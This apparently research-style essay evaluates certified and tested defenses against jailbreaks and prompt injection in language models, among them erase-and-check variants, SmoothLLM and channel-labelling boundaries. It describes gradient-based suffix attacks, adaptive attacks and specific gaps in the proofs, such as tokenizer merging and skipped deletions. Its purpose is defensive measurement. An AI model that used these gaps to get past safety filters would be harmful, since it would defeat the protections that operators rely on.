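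An average over attacks can hide the most successful one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that four attacks on Vicuna behind erase-and-check succeeded 0, 17, 1 and 24 percent of the time. The average is 10.5 percent, but an attacker would choose the attack with the 24 percent success rate. These rates also don't show how many successful attacks used requests that the safety filter missed even in plain form, and how many relied on changes that the certificate does not cover. Developers can help readers separate the two by publishing the filter's detection rate on plain requests.

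Claims based on small adaptive tests should be modest. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) tests a defense that uses image captions in a second safety check. On one set of 50 coding prompts, the attack success rate was 78 percent without the defense, 6 percent with it, and 24 percent under the better of two adaptive attacks. With so few prompts, the true rate for that attack could be anywhere from about 14 to 37 percent. The paper describes the result as "not trivially bypassed, not evidence of robustness". It also reports that combining the two attacks lowered the success rate to 2 percent, but an attacker would use the better one alone, so 24 percent is the figure to quote.

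### A model report for RandEC

| Item | RandEC, sampling ratio 0.3 |
|---|---|
| Program | Runs a DistilBERT filter on the full prompt and on six of the 20 versions with 1 to 20 tokens deleted from the end. Draws the six afresh for each submission. |
| Attacks covered | Up to 20 whole tokens after a harmful request. Leaves out text added elsewhere, rewording, and letters joined to the request's last word. |
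| Premises | The filter flags the plain request (measured: 120 of 120). The attacker cannot predict the draw (assumed; depends on the implementation). |
| Failure probability | 5 percent for the estimate of the filter's detection rate. |
| Worst-case floor | 0.3 times the filter's detection rate, for each submission. This is at least 29 percent for requests like those tested. |
| Static tests | More than 90 percent detected. The attack was a Greedy Coordinate Gradient search aimed at the filter alone, with suffixes of up to 20 tokens. |
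| Adaptive tests | None published as of December 2026. |
| Safe prompts | Wrongly flags no more than the complete procedure does, which is less than 2 percent of 120 easy prompts. |

The 0.3 is the chance that the six draws include the deletion that restores the original request. With unlimited retries, the floor gives almost no protection.

The floor is 29 percent instead of 30 because 120 correct answers out of 120 establish a detection rate of only 97.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence:

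$$0.05^{1/120} \approx 0.975, \qquad 0.3 \times 0.975 \approx 0.29.$$

Kumar and colleagues calculate their error bars with a standard formula, $\sqrt{a(100-a)/(N-1)}$ for an accuracy of $a$ percent on $N$ prompts. At 100 percent accuracy, the formula gives an error of zero regardless of the number of prompts. Showing that the filter flags at least 99.9 percent of such prompts would take about 3,000 correct answers in a row.

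Llama 2's 92 percent has a similar problem because its 60,000 random draws all come from the same 520 requests. The draws measure the model's average on those requests very precisely, but the true rate for new requests of the same kind could be about 90 percent.

The entry about joined letters follows from the theorem's assumption that the attacker's tokens come after the request's tokens. Real attackers send text, which the tokenizer then splits. If a request ends in "bomb" and the attacker adds an "s", the tokenizer may read "bombs" as a single token. Deleting that token also removes the request's last word, so none of the versions equals the original request. The filter would probably flag this prompt anyway, but the proof does not cover it. The complete procedure has the same gap.

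### SmoothLLM and GreedyEC

For SmoothLLM, the developer has to separate what the theorem proves from what someone measured. Using Kumarappan and Mehrotra's figures for Llama 2, a short report could read:

> SmoothLLM with 10 copies and 10 percent of characters swapped has no proven lower bound on how often it stops an attacker who chooses the suffix. In static tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, Greedy Coordinate Gradient suffixes still worked after six character changes about 5 percent of the time. If such a suffix makes up 100 characters of a 240-character prompt, the vote across copies should stop at least 88 percent of submissions. In adaptive tests, the designers' attack did no better than the static one, and PAIR's success rate rose from 6 to 8 percent.

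The 88 percent is far below the vote formula's result, in which all but 2 in 100,000 attacks fail, because the formula assumes that every suffix is equally fragile. The 88 percent depends only on the average number of copies on which an attack works. That average is about 0.7 out of 10, or 7 percent, allowing for copies in which too few changes reach the suffix. An attack must work on at least six copies to win the vote. If more than 12 percent of attacks did so, the average would exceed $0.12 \times 6 = 0.72$ copies, so at least 88 percent must fail. This bound holds for any mixture of fragile and sturdy suffixes, but only if future attacks resemble the measured ones.

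A developer could also report how decisive each vote was. Pratap and colleagues calculate a confidence bound from the votes. At their confidence level, a vote needs at least six copies to show that a majority of all possible altered copies would agree, and in a vote of 10 copies, at least nine must agree. The bound covers only random changes to the prompt received, so a jailbreak that still works after those changes can produce a decisive vote in its favor.

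GreedyEC has no floor against the suffixes used in its tests, and the developer should say so in the first sentence:

> GreedyEC with nine iterations has no guarantee against two or more added tokens. It detected more than 94 percent of prompts with suffixes of up to 20 tokens. A Greedy Coordinate Gradient search had optimized those suffixes against the filter alone. GreedyEC wrongly flagged fewer than 4 percent of safe prompts. As of December 2026, nobody has published an adaptive test.

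GreedyEC is guaranteed to catch a harmful request with one added token, provided the filter flags the original request. Its first iteration deletes each token in turn, so one of the shortened prompts is the original request, which has a harmful score above one half. GreedyEC keeps the prompt with the highest score, which must be at least as high, so it flags the prompt. With two added tokens, the first deletion can remove a word of the request, and the argument fails. The guarantee has little practical value because attackers rarely limit themselves to one token, but working it out shows exactly where the proof stops holding.

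### How users may misread a certificate

In a position paper at ICML 2025, Cullen and colleagues warn that even a correct certificate can mislead. People who hear that a system has "guaranteed" robustness may assume it is secure in general and neglect other protections. Certificates may then provide what they call "security theater". They also argue that a certificate cannot show whether someone has tampered with an input, since an adversarial image can also have a certified radius.

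That argument is correct for a certificate of unspecified size, but a large enough radius rules out a successful attack within the threat model. Suppose an attacker can change an image by at most 0.5, and the image that arrives has a certified radius of 0.75. The original image lies inside that radius, so the classifier gives it the same answer. That answer can be wrong only if the classifier is also wrong about the original. With a radius of 0.3, the original might lie outside, and the user learns nothing about tampering. Cullen and colleagues accept that the answer stays constant if the attacker's limit is known, so their objection applies mainly to users who see a radius but don't know that limit.

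Erase-and-check gives a more direct guarantee about the prompt that arrived. If it labels a prompt safe, the filter has accepted every version with up to 20 tokens deleted from the end. The prompt therefore cannot be a request that the filter would flag followed by a suffix of up to 20 tokens. RandEC skips 14 of the 20 deletions before labeling a prompt safe, and any of those 14 might have restored such a request.

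Cullen and colleagues make several recommendations, and cases from other defenses support most of them.

- **Explain what a radius means.** With pixel values from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of $\ell_2$ size 1.73, so a certificate for 0.5 doesn't cover it. An example like this tells a buyer more than the number alone. The developer also has to name the distance, because a radius in one distance may guarantee far less in another.
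- **Test on realistic data.** Erase-and-check rarely flagged the easy safe prompts in its original tests but caused one model to refuse many harmless questions in XSTest.
- **Compare time, memory and parallel work.** The 21 checks in erase-and-check don't depend on each other, so a system with enough processors can run them all at once. GreedyEC has to finish each iteration before it starts the next. The "faster" version could therefore make users wait longer.
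- **Publish code that others can audit.** Cullen and colleagues point to OpenDP, a library for private data analysis whose developers check both code and proofs. Annamalai and colleagues could find undisclosed shuffling only because a project's code was public.

The advice to show certificates only to people with trusted access is harder to apply. An attacker can use an input's certified radius to rule out places to search, so hiding the radius makes sense when attackers can't run the model themselves. Attackers who have the model's weights can calculate it anyway. Users need the system's overall certified accuracy and the premises of the guarantee to assess it, and publishing these helps attackers much less.

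Cullen and colleagues agree that a certificate improves security even if it covers only some attacks, but they expect overconfidence to cancel much of the benefit. Their evidence about users comes from research on differential privacy, not from measurements of how people read robustness certificates. The case for a partial certificate seems stronger if developers state its scope clearly. Erase-and-check covers every suffix of up to 20 tokens for each request that its filter flags, which is still useful to a user who knows that it doesn't cover fictional stories. Withdrawing the certificate would remove this protection without making the remaining attacks any less dangerous.

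### Existing guidance

Carlini and colleagues (2019) ask researchers to define a precise threat model, attack their own defense adaptively, describe their attacks in full and release their code. Most of this advice still applies, though they wrote mainly about image classifiers.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current reference from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary taxonomy of attacks and defenses. It recommends that researchers who propose a defense also try to break it, and that they measure robustness together with properties such as accuracy. It warns that many defenses lack provable guarantees, but its glossary doesn't define "certificate", "guarantee" or "adaptive attack", though it does define "formal methods" and "red teaming". Its list of image defenses that have shown resilience includes adversarial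 training, which is supported only by test results, alongside randomized smoothing and formal verification, which come with proofs.

A developer can follow both documents and still leave readers unsure how much of a certificate still holds after an approximation. To prevent this, the developer can state the minimum that is still guaranteed and label each premise as proved, measured or assumed.

### A proved boundary and a measured defense

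In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (July 2026), Shkolnikov separates proof from measurement for a defense against prompt injection. Ordinary program code labels each input by the channel it came through, such as the operator's instructions, the user's request, a document or a web page. It then chooses the task and authorizes outside actions using only the trusted channels. Shkolnikov checked 8,729 input configurations and found no counterexample, and a further argument extends the result to inputs that pass through any number of steps.

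The proof covers actions but not the text of the answer. In one failure, the operator asked for a summary of the relationship between two characters, but an injected instruction made the model write a haiku instead. To reduce such failures, Shkolnikov has the language model strip commands from untrusted text before using it, and reports only measured rates for this step. The protected model withstood 94 percent of static attacks, compared with 27 percent for the unprotected model. Under the strongest adaptive attacks, with a budget of 10 for each scenario, it held in 87 percent of 30 scenarios (95 percent confidence interval, 70 to 95 percent). The interval includes 94 percent, so the drop could be due to chance.

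Shkolnikov also shows how much the grading rule can change a result. A simple search for the injected word gives the defense 85 percent and the unprotected model 25 percent. A rule that also credits the program code for blocking attacks gives the defense 98 percent and the unprotected model 97.6 percent. The defense seems very helpful under the first rule and almost useless under the second, so a developer has to publish the rule with the result.

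Two of the paper's phrases need care. It says that the boundary holds "unconditionally" under adaptive attack, but the proof assumes, as the paper clearly states, that nobody has compromised the operator, the part that labels the channels, the code that enforces the rules or the part that carries out actions. It also calls a defense that its own authors could not break "only a floor". The 87 percent is not a floor in the sense of a proved minimum, because a better attacker could push it lower, and the text defense's floor is zero.

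### Floors, test results and deployment

Some defenders will find worst-case floors too pessimistic to guide decisions. An adversarially trained network and an undefended one may both have a floor of zero, although the first is much harder to attack. Real attackers may also be less sophisticated than researchers. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, and none had used optimization. The study supports testing against simple attacks, but it can't show that stronger ones are rare, because a page that fooled the detector completely would not have been marked as uncertain.

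The opposing view is that test results mislead because attackers adapt, as they did against most of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues examined. A defender who relied on test results alone would prefer GreedyEC, which detected 94 percent of attacks, to RandEC, which detected 90 percent. The choice changes if enough attackers adapt. Suppose that ordinary attackers do as well as the published attack, that adaptive attackers reach the worst case, and that the filter flags every plain request. If a share $s$ of submissions comes from adaptive attackers, the share of attacks that gets through is

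$$\text{RandEC: } 0.10(1-s) + 0.70s, \qquad \text{GreedyEC: } 0.06(1-s) + s.$$

| Share of submissions from adaptive attackers | Gets past RandEC | Gets past GreedyEC |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 6% |
| 5% | 13% | 11% |
| 12% | 17% | 17% |
| 50% | 40% | 53% |
| 100% | 70% | 100% |

GreedyEC is the better choice when fewer than about 12 percent of submissions come from adaptive attackers, and RandEC is better above that. To make this comparison, the defender needs the floor, the test result, and an estimate of $s$, which can rise quickly once people share a suffix that works.

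If each successful attack does little harm, the defender can start from the measured rates and revise the estimate of $s$ as complaints arrive. If a single success would be serious, the floor and the number of permitted attempts matter more, and neither variant protects well enough. The defender can instead run all 21 checks against suffixes, but the complete check is too slow for scattered tokens. In that case, the defender should plan for some attacks to succeed and limit what the model can do when one does.
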